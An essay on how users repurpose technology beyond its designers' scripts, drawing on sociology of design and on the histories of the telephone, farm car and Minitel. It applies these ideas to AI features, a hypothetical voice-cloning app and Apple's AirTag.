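# Anticipating how users will repurpose AI features

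## Background: scripts, affordances and appropriation

People often use technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), for things its designers did not plan. In March 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released an image generator that could put legible text into a picture. Its examples included menus, invitations and diagrams. Within a week users were posting realistic restaurant receipts for meals nobody had eaten, some with food stains added. OpenAI had not set out to help people cheat on their expenses, though the possibility seems obvious in hindsight. Sociologists and design researchers were asking how much developers can know about such uses before release, in the case of lamps and office computers, long before anyone asked it about chatbots, and they developed most of the vocabulary for answering the question.

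### Scripts

The central term, "script", comes from a chapter by Madeleine Akrich, a sociologist at the École des Mines in Paris, in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). She argues that designers have to guess about the world their product will enter. They assume that its future users will have particular tastes, skills, motives and political prejudices, and that morals, science and the economy will develop in particular ways. A script consists of the assumptions about users, settings and purposes that designers build into a technology, much as a film script lays down the characters, the set and the action. The script of a simple tool is easy to infer. An Angolan hoe has two handles because women use it with children on their backs. A labourer's stake with a single point takes two people to drive in, so its maker must have expected two people to use it.

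The chapter's main case is a solar lighting kit with a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. A French government agency wanted to promote new energy sources, help the French photoelectric-cell industry find a market, and meet what its informants described as a need for lighting in poorer countries. The kit's designers wanted it to work under all circumstances, and they seem to have regarded the owner as a danger to it. They chose nonstandard plugs and watertight batteries to stop people from interfering, kept the wires short because long ones would reduce performance, and left out a separate switch in case someone used it to get into the circuit. Akrich then went to Africa and watched people use the kit. The wires did not fit rooms of different sizes, and no market outside the capital sold the right tubes or batteries. The only switch was on the lamp, normally out of reach, and the contractor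 had forbidden owners to call in a local electrician.

Each of those choices had a sensible reason. The manufacturers were negotiating with the agency that gave the kits away and the government that received them, neither of which would use the kits. Akrich admits that the plugs, the direct current and the batteries had not struck her as important before she left Paris, even though she had already heard the designers explain the kit. This is even more discouraging for anyone who hopes to foresee problems from a drawing. Her method, de-scription, follows from that experience. The analyst works out a technology's script by comparing the user its designers imagined with the people who use it. This requires real users or, failing that, a breakdown, a dispute or a move to an unfamiliar country.

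Some users follow the script, though not always for the designers' reasons. The electricity company in the Ivory Coast wanted villages to divide their land permanently into private and public plots before it put up power lines. Until then, elders had allotted land according to need. Villages accepted the change partly because they hoped to get better teachers and health care as well as electricity.

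Other users rewrite the script. Solar power systems in French Polynesia had a regulator that cut the power when the battery ran low, which protected the battery and was meant to teach restraint. Owners whose television went dark in the evening phoned the electrician. He grew tired of night calls and wired a fused circuit around the regulator, so that owners could restore the current themselves and leave the repair until morning. Akrich later sorted what users do to a finished product into four forms, but the Polynesian case already has the main elements: a rule built into the hardware, an ordinary wish that the rule frustrates, and someone with the skill to get around it.

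In *Les objets techniques et leurs utilisateurs, de la conception à l'action*, Akrich (1993) responded to the criticism that this approach treats users as rather limited actors, who can only conform to the designers' assumptions or depart from them. Part of her answer was to examine how much designers imagine about users. She went through the archives of a French fibre-optic cable project of the 1980s, focusing on debates about the box to be installed in each subscriber's home. These covered whether the telephone would be in the living room or the hall, how near the hi-fi would be to the television, and whether some members of the household should have a key to control what the others watched. The specification even took account of glare from the room lights. Akrich found that almost every technical decision involved some explicit thought about the user.

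A team can think about its users constantly and still know little about them. These designers' evidence about users was uneven. They drew on personal experience and common sense, an in-house poll about the box's looks, and outside ergonomic tests with real users, and they often chose a method based on whom they had to persuade.

### Testing, and who shapes whom

Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, argued in a chapter of Law's *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991) that companies help to produce the users they are trying to learn about. He called this configuring the user, which meant defining who the users are and setting limits on what they are likely to do. For eighteen months he worked as a project management assistant at a firm that made microcomputers, mainly for schools, while it developed a new range. Staff there insisted that insiders could not think like users. When Woolgar offered to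 play a naive user in the firm's usability trials, a colleague criticised him sharply for supposing that he could. The testers considered using polytechnic students but ruled them out for reasons of secrecy. The six people who finally tested the new machine were Woolgar, two night-shift workers from the factory, the head of the section that ran the trials, a technical writer, and a psychologist on a temporary job with the company.

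The trials took place in the sitting room of a terraced house. Observers kept telling the subjects how a real user would behave, and stepped in when somebody was going badly wrong. One woman couldn't find where to plug in a printer and called herself thick, until the observers realised that they had given her a lead for an older machine. The trials did catch faults, such as a diagram in the manual that gave one subject trouble and that a writer redrew for the next draft. But the testers set the tasks, so trials of this kind are unlikely to reveal uses the testers hadn't thought of. Woolgar grants that configuring never rules out "unexpected and uninvited uses", and adds that insiders dismiss such uses as bizarre.

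Not everyone at the firm wanted to ask customers directly, either. One employee told Woolgar that users "can only know about what's available at the moment". The remark is self-serving, since it leaves the company to decide what comes next, but it is also partly true, and it applies fairly well to AI features that have no close predecessor.

Mackay and colleagues (2000) replied in *Reconfiguring the user* that designers are configured too. They studied a software development method that keeps users involved throughout, and found that both the users and the designers' own organisations configured the designers. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams, in *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology*, trace the disagreement to what each researcher observed. Woolgar watched designers act on and talk about an imagined user, whereas Mackay's team also studied the technology as people adopted it. Hyysalo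 and colleagues argue that new technologies take shape in many places over years or decades, so studying one setting for a few months gives a lopsided picture. A developer who tests a feature in-house before release has much the same limited view as Woolgar had.

In *How Users and Non-Users Matter*, the introduction to a collection of case studies, Oudshoorn and Pinch (2003) go further and treat users as creative at every stage from design onwards, modifying, domesticating, redesigning and resisting technologies as well as consuming them. One chapter follows a company that designed its women's shaver, the Ladyshave, for customers it assumed were afraid of technology. A library summary of the collection calls the usual line between users and producers "largely artificial". That seems too strong, since the woman with the wrong printer lead had not designed the socket. But if users keep shaping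 a product after its release, some of its later uses depend on things they have yet to invent, and no study before release could find those uses.

### Affordances

People can use a product in ways its script doesn't cover. Researchers call these possibilities affordances, a term the psychologist James Gibson coined for the relation between animals and their surroundings. The same pond surface affords standing to a water bug but not to a cow. Schulz-Schaeffer explains in *Affordance, Role, and Script as Complementary Concepts of Artefact-User Interaction* that Gibson thought an affordance exists whether or not the individual animal notices or needs it.

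Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988 and focused on the affordances that people perceive. In his view, a good designer makes the wanted actions visible. The handle of a porcelain cup should look easy to grasp, but the design need not show that the cup is also easy to throw. Norman held that shape alone can convey this, as when a slot shows that something goes into it. Schulz-Schaeffer doubts that shape is enough. A car's radiator grille is full of slots, but people don't put coins in it because they have learned what different slots are for. Early pinball machines carried instructions for working the coin slide and releasing the ball; by the 1980s manufacturers could leave most of them out. Hardly anyone has this kind of knowledge about a new AI feature, so its first users presumably rely on what they know about whatever it resembles, such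 as a search box or a conversation.

Unplanned uses tend to start with actions that nobody has advertised. In the 1991 paper *Technology Affordances*, the design researcher William Gaver distinguished whether an action is possible from whether anything visible indicates it. A hidden affordance is a possible action that nothing indicates. A false affordance is an indicated action that isn't possible, such as walking through a door painted on a wall. OpenAI advertised readable text in pictures, but using it to make a convincing fake receipt was a hidden affordance until somebody posted one.

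An older example comes from Akrich's fieldwork in Senegal, where an administration gave small generators to village youth groups, which then rented them out to neighbours. The fuel tank made this easy because borrowers could pay for the fuel they used, although it is very unlikely that the tank was designed with rentals in mind. A solar panel has no tank, and its output depends on climate and latitude, so the owner and borrower have no comparable way to measure what an evening's use costs.

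The sociologist Jenny Davis argues that we should ask how an object affords something, for whom and under what circumstances, instead of treating an affordance as simply present or absent. In a 2016 article, she and James Chouinard set out six degrees of pressure, in which an object may request, demand, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. The pressure on a person depends on whether they perceive the possibility, have the skill to act on it, and have the standing or permission. In these terms, the Polynesian regulator refused most householders an evening's television and at worst discouraged it for an electrician.

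For anticipating repurposing, it works better to define an affordance broadly, as an action that a feature makes possible for a particular user in a particular setting, whether or not the designer intended it. Schulz-Schaeffer would reserve the word for things that nearly everybody in a culture knows how to do with a common feature. His definition is tidier, but it leaves out the uses that only a few people have found so far, which developers most need to hear about.

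### Why a chatbot has a looser script than a hair dryer

A hair dryer has a fan, a heating element, a nozzle and a switch with perhaps three positions. Its designers expected people to use it on wet hair in a bathroom or bedroom. People also use hair dryers to dry paint, loosen price stickers and thaw frozen pipes. These all use a stream of warm air, so a patient engineer could list most such uses in an afternoon.

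No comparable list exists for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Users type requests in ordinary words, and they use the same text box whether they want a sonnet, an answer about tax or a forged reference. Departing from the script is also easier. The Polynesian householder needed an electrician, but a chatbot user only has to write another sentence, which most people can already do. Developers are themselves unsure what their models can do, because training produces abilities that nobody specified one by one, so many affordances of a new model are hidden from its makers as well as its users.

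There is still a script in the training that makes some answers more likely than others, in the instructions that a company gives the model before the conversation starts, in the terms of use and the price, and in the features around the model, such as memory or file upload, which often have narrower purposes than the model does. Designers who try to design for everyone are also still influenced by their own assumptions. AcaWiki's summary of *Configuring the User as Everybody*, a study by Nelly Oudshoorn and colleagues, describes two digital services whose makers intended them for everybody but produced designs that mostly reflected their own interests and ways of thinking. One of them, New Topia, ran through a television and a telephone line, and testing after the launch showed that its users were mainly young single men without computers.

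Developers also try to tighten the script at certain points by training a model to refuse some requests. Latour, a French sociologist who worked on the same questions as Akrich, contrasts two ways of getting drivers to wear seat belts. A driver can ignore a flashing light and an alarm, but an ignition wired to a sensor in the belt will not start the engine until the belt is fastened. A refusal is meant to work like the sensor. But the sensor only has to detect whether the belt is fastened, while a model has to sort requests by their meaning and probable purpose, based on what the user chooses to type.

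### Harmless appropriation, misuse and jailbreaking

Users appropriate a technology when they use it for their own purposes beyond its script, and much of this is harmless. For example, a teacher might use an image generator to make fake receipts for a lesson on household budgets, or someone might ask a programming assistant to plan a wedding menu.

An employee who submits one of those receipts to an employer is misusing the generator. Misuse means deliberately using a technology in a way that may cause harm, and it need not involve breaking a safeguard. The employee may have typed the same words as the teacher and received the same picture. The harm comes later, in an accounts department that the developer never sees. If the developer refused all requests for receipts, it would stop the lesson along with the fraud. Some misuse also follows the script, as when a swindler asks a writing assistant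 for a polite, persuasive letter, which is the kind of task it was designed for.

Jailbreaking is getting an AI model to produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. The word earlier meant removing a manufacturer's limits from a device such as a phone. A jailbreak by definition defeats a safeguard, but it may do no further harm. Some people attempt one out of curiosity or because a refusal seemed silly to them, and their motives can be as everyday as those of the Polynesian television watchers.

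Confusing these three leads to bad forecasts. A developer that counts jailbreaks learns how well its refusals hold but very little about expense fraud. Misuse that breaks no safeguard is also harder to detect, because it can look like ordinary use to the developer. The Ivorian electricity company had a similar problem in Abobo, a suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers. According to a company newspaper that Akrich quotes, the ratio of billed to supplied energy there fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in a year. The company could see that something was wrong, but illegal connections, corrupt employees or a trade in meters could each have explained the drop. A simple tap could stop one type of meter from counting. Because the meter could not show whether the customer was to blame, the company's agents had orders to replace defective ones without penalising their owners.

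Developers search for misuse and jailbreaks before release by red teaming, in which people or programs test a system by acting as adversaries or careless users. A red team can report safeguards that fail and harmful uses that no safeguard covers.

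## How users repurposed the telephone, the farm car and Minitel

Makers of earlier technologies had no red teams and mostly learned about unplanned uses from customers after the sale. Historians and journalists have documented three such cases well. Americans used the telephone for conversation while companies were selling it for business and errands. Farmers ran saws and corn shellers off their car engines. In France, people chatted with strangers on Minitel, a national network of small home terminals that the state had built to deliver information. Asking the same six questions of each case makes them easier to compare: what use the makers expected, what users did, who found the new use, how it spread, how the company responded, and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

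### The telephone

Telephone promoters in the United States expected the telephone to have the same uses as the telegraph because it descended from it, the sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) found in *Gardez le contact! L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, a history of American telephone advertising. People sent telegrams when they had something definite to say, and kept them short. Early advertisements recommended the telephone for passing on news, ordering groceries and sending urgent messages, according to the university radio series *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*. Companies sold it mainly to businesses, and to households as a help with the housework. They also tried to teach callers to be quick and businesslike.

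Callers wanted to chat. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 1909 a telephone company manager surveyed the calls on his lines and classed 30 per cent of them as "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average. This was a single survey, and the manager decided what counted as gossip, so a call to ask after a sick sister could have been classed either way. But he found many gossip calls even though he disliked them. Women were especially keen on the telephone. According to Blackwell's synopsis of *America Calling*, a later book by the same sociologist about three Californian communities, they used it to organise their children's friendships and church activities, and to relieve the loneliness of farm life.

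No single person discovered that the telephone could be used for socializing. Anyone who could order groceries by telephone could also ask the grocer about his family, so the habit could spread as fast as subscriptions did. About 42 per cent of American households had a telephone in 1929, before the Depression reduced that share.

The companies had a commercial reason to dislike gossip. Where subscribers paid a flat rate for local calls, a long chat kept the line busy and brought in no extra money. Long-distance callers paid more for longer calls, so companies had less reason to hurry them. Accounts differ on when the companies changed their minds. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a 1911 Californian advertisement that called the telephone "a Blessing to the Farmer's Wife", who could no longer be lonesome, and says that firms had realised sociable calls made money. The Engines of Our Ingenuity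 dates the change to the 1920s, when Bell started telling long-distance customers "Your voice is you!" Companies may well have changed at different times.

Fischer concludes that consumers alone were responsible for the outcome, despite the industry's resistance. That gives the companies slightly too little credit, since at least one of them was selling the telephone as a relief from loneliness by 1911. Their problem was misjudging the value of the new use, rather than a lack of foresight. The manager of 1909 had measured that use and still regarded it as a fault in his customers.

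### The farm car

Early car makers expected their cars to carry passengers, and the first cars that farmers saw usually belonged to rich people from the city. Many farmers tried to stop them, and anyone forecasting rural uses of the car from reports of this resistance would have predicted sabotage. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) describes farmers who shot at motorists and ploughed up roads. Near Sacramento in 1909, farmers dug ditches across several roads and caught thirteen cars.

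Some farmers used the car's engine to power other machines. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas explained how in a letter to the *Rural New Yorker*, a farm journal. The farmer blocked up the rear axle to lift the wheels off the ground, then ran a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, grinder, saw or pump, so that the turning wheel drove the machine. Farmers later did the same with hay balers, cider presses and washing machines, and one rancher used a Cadillac to power his sheep shears. By 1915 a farmer in Maine had put his car to so many uses that the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or agricultural machinery.

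Nearly everyone who adapted a farm car was a man who had already worked with steam or stationary petrol engines. Kline and Pinch connect this with the division of labour on farms, where skill with machines was part of being a man. They found only one woman who had adapted a car herself, an independent farmer who used hers to pull a hay rake in 1918. A photograph from about 1930 shows a Kansas farmer who has jacked up a Model T to power a washing machine, while his daughter does the washing.

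The practice spread through letters to farm journals and then as the number of cars grew. The country had 458,500 registered motor vehicles in 1910, according to Flink's *The Car Culture* (1975). By 1920, 30 per cent of farm households had a car, compared with 24 per cent of other households. Accessory firms began selling kits in 1912 and advertised them heavily from 1917, when the war had made labourers and horses scarce. One $35 kit took power directly from the crankshaft at the front of the car. More elaborate kits, costing $97.50 to $350, turned the car into a tractor, and Kline and Pinch counted twenty-two companies that made them.

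When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven car manufacturers in 1906 about using a car as a stationary engine, six firmly opposed it. They worried mainly about damage to the engine or to the differential, the gear that lets the two rear wheels turn at different speeds. Jacking up only one wheel did strain the differential. The journal advised readers to buy a stationary engine instead, which it regularly advertised. In 1919 it changed its position and recommended kits for using a car this way, which by then it also advertised.

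Ford was much keener on repurposing. A photograph from 1903 shows Henry Ford sawing wood with one of his own cars. Soon after the Model T came out in late 1908, the editor of the company's magazine, *Ford Times*, told farmers that with a little ingenuity a car engine could run the cream separator. In 1912 the magazine reprinted a newspaper poem in which a car gets up at four in the morning, milks the cows and washes the clothes.

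The company became less encouraging as it prepared to sell farmers a separate truck and tractor. In 1916 it told dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted Ford cars into trucks and "other makeshifts". In 1918 it warned that such conversions would void the warranty. That year a tractor makers' association also asked the War Industries Board, which controlled steel, to ban conversion kits, though it isn't clear whether the board agreed. Better products probably did more than threats to end the practice. Farmers bought tractors that could drive a belt, many of them with cheap government loans in the 1930s, and by the early 1950s they had stopped using their cars for such work.

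How foreseeable the practice was depends on the date. Ford had five years of published examples before the Model T, and its founder had tried the idea himself, so it was almost an intended use of that car. The earliest car makers had less evidence, but farmers were already used to running machines from an engine by belt, and a maker who had spent a week on a farm might have noticed this.

### Minitel

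Minitel came out of a French government plan to modernise a very bad telephone system. The plan included a terminal in each home to replace the paper directory, which the telephone authority estimated would need 100,000 tons of paper a year by 1985. *Telematique and Messageries Roses*, Howard Rheingold's chapter on French online life, describes two trials that began in 1981. At Vélizy, near Paris, 2,500 households got about twenty information services on their television screens. In Strasbourg, a regional newspaper sponsored a smaller trial called Gretel, which Michel Landaret ran.

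Landaret's team monitored how people used Gretel and saw newcomers typing one useless command after another. They added a help channel that let staff send a message to a user's screen and let the user reply. Landaret told Rheingold in 1992 that a user had "cracked" the channel to talk with friends, and that his team then improved the feature and made it an official part of the service.

Philippe Le Roux (1994), who joined Gretel from Paris by modem, gave another version, in which the culprit was a hacker visiting a friend who had a terminal, and Landaret told the technicians to watch and intervene only if the system was at risk. In *The Minitel was the precursor to the World Wide Web*, Wagstaff (2009) dates the episode to October 1981 and says an engineer recommended closing the hole. His column shares so many details with Le Roux's account that it is probably not independent evidence. In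 all three versions, one person found the trick, the staff saw it because they were monitoring the system, and Landaret let it continue.

Six months later, Gretel's users were connected for a total of 700 hours a day, compared with 100 to 300 at Vélizy, where people could look things up but not write to each other. Landaret remembered starting with a few dozen users, who could hardly have reached 700 hours a day, so the trial must have grown in the meantime. Without the number of users at each site, nobody can say how much of the difference came from messaging.

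The national planners were harder to convince. When Henri de Maublanc, then an executive at the telephone company, proposed a chat service to the system's architects, "they said I was crazy". Chat services soon became the largest on the network. It helped that the company lent out most of the terminals free. *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* puts the number in service at 700,000 in April 1985 and 1.3 million at the end of that year. A billing system introduced in 1984 helped at least as much. The telephone company charged users by time and passed part of the money to the service's operator. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, telephone bills did not show which services a customer had visited, which suited users of the sex-chat rooms known as pink Minitel. At the peak, by Maublanc's estimate, people spent four million hours a month on messaging. At the roughly $10 an hour Le Roux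 remembers paying, that would have come to about $40 million a month.

Sometimes chat took over a service that had another purpose. Four medical graduates set up Service Médical, or SM, to give doctors summaries of medical journals. Le Roux, who was a regular, says the founders let their friends use its conferencing system, and friends of friends then tied up the lines until the doctors could no longer get in. In Rheingold's version, people saw the initials and assumed it was a service for sadomasochists. Either way, it became one of the biggest chat lines in France.

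Chat probably made up about a fifth of Minitel use in the early 1990s, less than people often suggest. Messaging had dropped to about 1.5 million hours a month by then, or 18 million a year, while IEEE Spectrum gives a total of more than 90 million hours for 1993, when use of the network peaked. Wagstaff's figure is close, at 19 per cent of connection time. Most of the remaining time went on services such as banking, train tickets and shopping, which the planners would have been happy to see.

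Some people had foreseen the general possibility. The 1978 report that set out the government's plan predicted "an infinite amount of lateral communication". The telephone was also an obvious precedent, as the philosopher Andrew Feenberg later pointed out. The help channel was a less likely place to look, but a tester who asked what else a person could do with a feature that put text on someone's screen might have found the trick in an evening.

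| | Telephone | Farm car | Minitel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use | Business, errands, urgent messages | Carrying passengers | Telephone directory and information services |
| What users did | Chatted (30% of calls in a 1909 survey) | Drove saws, pumps and other machines by belt, from 1903 at the latest | Sent each other messages, from 1981 |
| Who found it | Nobody in particular; women took it up eagerly | Farm men who knew engines | One user, or a user's visitor |
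| How it spread | With subscriptions: 42% of households in 1929 | Farm journals, Ford's magazine, kits from 1912; 30% of farm households had cars in 1920 | Official chat in Strasbourg, then paid national services from 1984; 1.3 million terminals by the end of 1985 |
| Company response | Discouraged it, then advertised it | Most makers objected; Ford publicised it, then sold trucks and tractors | Local staff adopted it; national planners resisted, then shared the revenue |
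| Could anyone have foreseen it? | Yes, and companies had measured it by 1909 | Yes, for the Model T | The wish to chat, yes; the route through the help channel, less easily |

### What recurs and what does not

In all three cases, people used a new device to get something they already wanted, such as company or a machine to do the sawing. LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) quotes Fischer's general rule that people typically use new technologies to do what they have always wanted to do, and that one thing they like is to stay in touch. The rule helps somewhat with forecasting, because developers can find out what people want before a product exists. But people have always wanted many things, including money, revenge and an easier life, so almost any use looks like an old need once it has happened. Fischer also allows for exceptions to the pattern of social use, such as books and television,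 and the belt-driven saw is another.

Another common feature is that the device could already do the new job. The telephone carried ordinary speech, the car had a turning wheel, and Gretel could put a message on a screen. People at Vélizy presumably wanted company as much as people in Strasbourg did, but they had no channel for it.

The companies also learned about the new uses quickly but, apart from Ford and Landaret's team, were slow to value them. The six car makers who objected in 1906 understood what farmers were doing. Telephone companies and Minitel's planners had a fixed idea of what their product was for, and treated conversation as a distraction until they saw that it could make money. A developer with very good monitoring could make the same mistake today if its staff dismiss every unexpected use as noise.

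The cases differ much more in how much skill the new use took, how quickly providers accepted it, and how long it lasted. Anybody could gossip on the telephone, but running a saw from a car took a mechanic. On Minitel, one clever person worked out the trick in an evening, and once the staff had built it into the service, nobody else needed any skill. Telephone companies took decades to accept conversation, while Landaret seems to have accepted the new use of Minitel almost immediately. People still talk on the telephone, but farmers gave up belt power once they could afford something better.

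The harms followed no common pattern either. When repurposing a farm car caused damage, it was usually to the differential. Minitel's worst problems appeared after the operator had approved the new use. Landaret told Rheingold about one user who spent 520 of the 720 hours in a month online, and about a two-month bill of more than $25,000. No safeguard had failed in these cases, because people were using the official feature as the operator now intended, but far too much.

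### Ihde's designer fallacy

The philosopher Don Ihde uses the term "designer fallacy" for the assumption that a designer's intentions determine how people will use a product. He compares it to the intentional fallacy in literary criticism, the mistake of taking a text to mean whatever its author intended. Ihde finds the designer fallacy in many accounts of technology, in which a designer shapes some pliable material to fit a purpose and the intended use follows. He argues that a better account would include unintended uses, the limits and possibilities of the material, and the culture in which people use the product. He describes technologies as multistable, meaning that the same object can have several settled uses in different settings. For example, a family could use a Model T both to drive to church and to saw wood.

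The three cases support him, because intentions did not determine how people used the telephone, the car or Minitel. For the car and Minitel, it is hard even to say what the intention was, since Ford and six other car makers disagreed, as did Landaret and the planners in Paris. Intentions still had some influence. Ford designed the Model T for country roads, which is partly why there were so many on farms, and plenty of people used Minitel to look up telephone numbers.

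Uses that nobody intended may still be predictable. Planners regularly predict traffic jams, which nobody intends. Ihde's argument shows that the designer's intention, taken alone, is poor evidence of how a technology will be used, but a forecaster can still study the other things on Ihde's list. Anyone could have inspected the car's rear wheel and asked what farmers did with engines without knowing what the manufacturer had in mind.

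Culture and institutions are harder for forecasters to account for, because they change after the forecast. Pink Minitel owed a great deal to a billing system that began three years after the Strasbourg trick, so a forecaster in 1981 could not have studied it. This is part of the dilemma David Collingridge described, that a technology's effects are hard to know while the technology is still easy to change.

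How much anyone can foresee also depends on how precise the forecast has to be. In 1980 it would have been reasonable to predict that Minitel users would want to talk to each other. Predicting that they would do it through the help channel would have taken hands-on testing, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that use would reach four million hours a month. The broad forecast might be enough to justify a developer in watching the message traffic, but not to work out how many moderators to hire.

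### The selection problem

This section relies on three cases that historians and journalists chose because something surprising happened. They rarely write about the unexpected uses of products that people used mostly as planned. The cases show that repurposing happens and how it can happen, but not what share of all products users repurpose in some important way.

The distortion can be large. Suppose that users repurpose 50 out of 1,000 new products, and that historians write about 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 950. Someone who read all the histories would find repurposing in 40 cases out of 50, or 80 per cent, when the true rate was 5 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would depend on what counts as important.

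The same problem exists within a single case. A few letters to a farm journal do not show how many car owners ever put a belt round a wheel. Kline and Pinch do better than most historians here because they report two samples of known size. In interviews with 23 farm families in New York State, seven recalled that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, pickup truck or source of power. Because that count includes neighbours and other uses, fewer than seven of the families may have used their own car as a stationary engine. A 1929 survey of 538 farms in Minnesota does not mention belt power from cars. These were prosperous farms, and two-thirds had a stationary engine, so their owners had little reason to jack up the car. The surveyor also may not have asked. The practice was common enough to support an industry in kits, but the evidence does not show whether a twentieth of farmers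 tried it or a third.

The uses also look more foreseeable than they were because people remember the predictions that came true. George Schmidt's letter of 1903 seems prophetic because other farmers did what he suggested. Farm journals must have printed many other ideas that nobody took up, and a manufacturer reading them at the time would not have known which to take seriously. To judge whether it could have picked out Schmidt's, we would need to count the failed suggestions too. Similarly, the 1978 report that predicted "lateral communication" made other bold forecasts, and this is one that people remember.

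To estimate a proper base rate of repurposing, researchers would need to list products or features at launch, before anyone knew how people would use them. They would then follow each one for a fixed time and record the unsurprising results as well as the surprising ones. AI developers are better placed to do this than historians of the farm car, since they know when they released each feature and often have records of its use.

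Harmful uses would be the hardest to count even then. The farmers who wrote to the *Rural New Yorker* were proud of what they had done and wanted others to copy it, but someone who used the telephone for fraud in 1909 had good reason to keep quiet. Histories based on letters, advertisements and friendly interviews therefore probably miss more of the harmful uses than of the ingenious ones.

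## Writing down what an AI feature expects of its users

In *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (1987), Akrich recalls that the makers of the solar lighting kit described it to her as a panel that produced electricity, a battery that stored it and a lamp that used it. The description was accurate but mentioned no people. A developer who wants to do a de-scription before release has a similar difficulty, because there are no real users yet to compare with the imagined one.

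Akrich (1991), in *L'analyse socio-technique*, raises this objection herself. She replies that when a design team hesitates, it is nearly always unsure about the surroundings its product will enter, and that it can put the question to somebody who knows those surroundings. She admits that choosing the right person is a gamble. Still, this makes de-scription something a team can do while it can still change the product. A practical version has six steps:

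1. State what the feature is for.
2. Describe the user, the setting and the materials that the designers have in mind.
3. Note which assumptions the product enforces and which it leaves to instructions, terms of service or goodwill.
4. List the people whom the feature affects but who do not use it.
5. Find out where each assumption came from.
6. Compare each assumption with the evidence about real users.

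Suppose a company is about to release an app that copies a voice from a 15-second sample and reads text aloud in that voice.

### Purpose, user and setting

The purpose has to be narrow enough that some uses fall outside it. "Giving everyone a voice" would cover anything anyone did with the app. The team could instead write that the app lets newsletter publishers offer an audio edition without recording it.

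The imagined user is a writer at a desk with a microphone, a finished text and some subscribers who already know who she is. She records her own voice, checks the result and attaches the audio file to her newsletter. This description explains why the app has to export files, which it would not need to do if people only listened to the audio themselves.

The team should also write down what the feature has to do for people who will never use it. The solar kit had to please the agency that paid for it. The voice app has to please investors who count new accounts. That may be why the sample lasts only 15 seconds, since half an hour of reading aloud would put newcomers off. The short sample also means that a user needs very little of anyone's speech.

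### What the app enforces and what it leaves to users

According to Akrich, every design decision divides the work between the object and its surroundings. One example is a solar television for African villages without mains electricity. Its inventor put the electronics into half a dozen sealed boxes, each with its own colour and plug shape, so that a travelling technician could swap a faulty box but could not put one in the wrong place. The design also relied on the technician having spare boxes and the maintenance company staying in business, but nothing in the television could ensure either.

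Designers can also try to influence users through what Akrich calls pre-scriptions, the notices, contracts and advice that come with a product. For an AI feature these are mostly help pages, on-screen warnings and terms of service. The script of the voice app might look like this:

| Assumption | Means of enforcement | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is the account holder | A box to tick; terms of service | The designers all tried the app on themselves |
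| The speaker agrees to the copying | None of its own; the team thought it followed from the first assumption | Nobody can say |
| The user is an adult | A date of birth, which the user types in | Legal advice |
| The user has the right to use the text | Terms of service | Interviews with newsletter writers |
| Listeners know that the voice is synthetic | Advice on a help page | Interviews with newsletter writers |
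| The text is in English | The app rejects other languages | A market survey |
| Ten hours of audio a month is enough | The server stops at ten hours | The business plan |
| Anyone who wants the copy deleted can delete it | A button in the account settings | An earlier text-reading program |

The app strictly enforces only the assumptions about language and hours, which protect its quality and limit the company's costs. The assumptions that protect other people depend on a tick box or a help page. The table is invented, so it isn't evidence about real products, but the solar kit's special plugs likewise protected the equipment. Counting hours is also much easier than detecting consent.

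The second row is the most worrying because the team left consent unprotected without ever deciding to. The team assumed that people would copy their own voices, so the question of asking permission never came up. If users copy other people's voices instead, they may do so without consent.

A team that can only weakly enforce an expectation of its users still has to decide what to do. Akrich describes a similar choice in the French fibre-optic project. Only televisions with a particular socket could show the network's pictures at full quality, and many households had older sets. The designers could have left customers to buy a new television or built two kinds of output into every subscriber's box, but they chose to offer an optional extra box for the older sets.

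The voice app's team could likewise leave the speaker's identity to the terms of service. It could ask every new user to read a sentence aloud from the screen, and compare that voice with the sample. Or it could make this check standard and have staff review applications from people with a good reason to copy another voice. A man who has lost his speech to illness and has only old recordings could not pass the standard check, and he may need the app more than any newsletter writer does. Akrich notes that unstated preconditions can come to light as accusations of discrimination.

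She also says that no method will produce a complete list of assumptions. The cable designers assumed that subscribers had mains electricity and a television, and had no reason to discuss either. The voice app's team can safely leave out the assumption that users have a microphone, but it might also overlook the assumption that the speaker is alive and able to give permission.

### People affected who are not users

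A company can think about non-users before release and still misjudge who they are. In April 2021, Apple introduced the AirTag, a $29 iPhone accessory for finding keys, bags and other belongings (Apple, 2021). Almost a billion Apple devices could pick up a nearby tag's Bluetooth signal and report its location to the owner. Apple said the tag was "designed to find items, not people" (Fortune, 2021).

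Apple knew that somebody might hide an AirTag among another person's things, so an iPhone would warn its owner if an unknown tag was travelling with them. To protect people without iPhones, a tag would make a noise when it moved after a set time away from its owner. At launch that time was three days, according to iDrop News' *Domestic Violence Advocates Fear AirTags Don't Offer Enough Protection*.

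This left people without iPhones with much weaker protection. Tom's Guide's *Apple AirTags' anti-stalking features come with a dangerous loophole* estimated that slightly under half of American smartphones were iPhones, and WIRED's *Apple's AirTags Are a Gift to Stalkers* noted that some victims had no phone at all. Those who lived with their stalker were even worse off, because the three days restarted whenever the tag came back within range of its owner's phone, so the sound might never come. Corbin Streett of the National Network to End Domestic Violence, an American charity, told reporters that Apple was thinking of "stranger danger" and asked about the person a victim comes home to every day.

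So Apple had considered a non-user, but it imagined that she carried an iPhone and did not know her stalker. Apple could reasonably assume that the customer had an iPhone, since the tag did not work without an Apple device. It seems to have assumed the same of the person being followed, even though that person had not bought anything.

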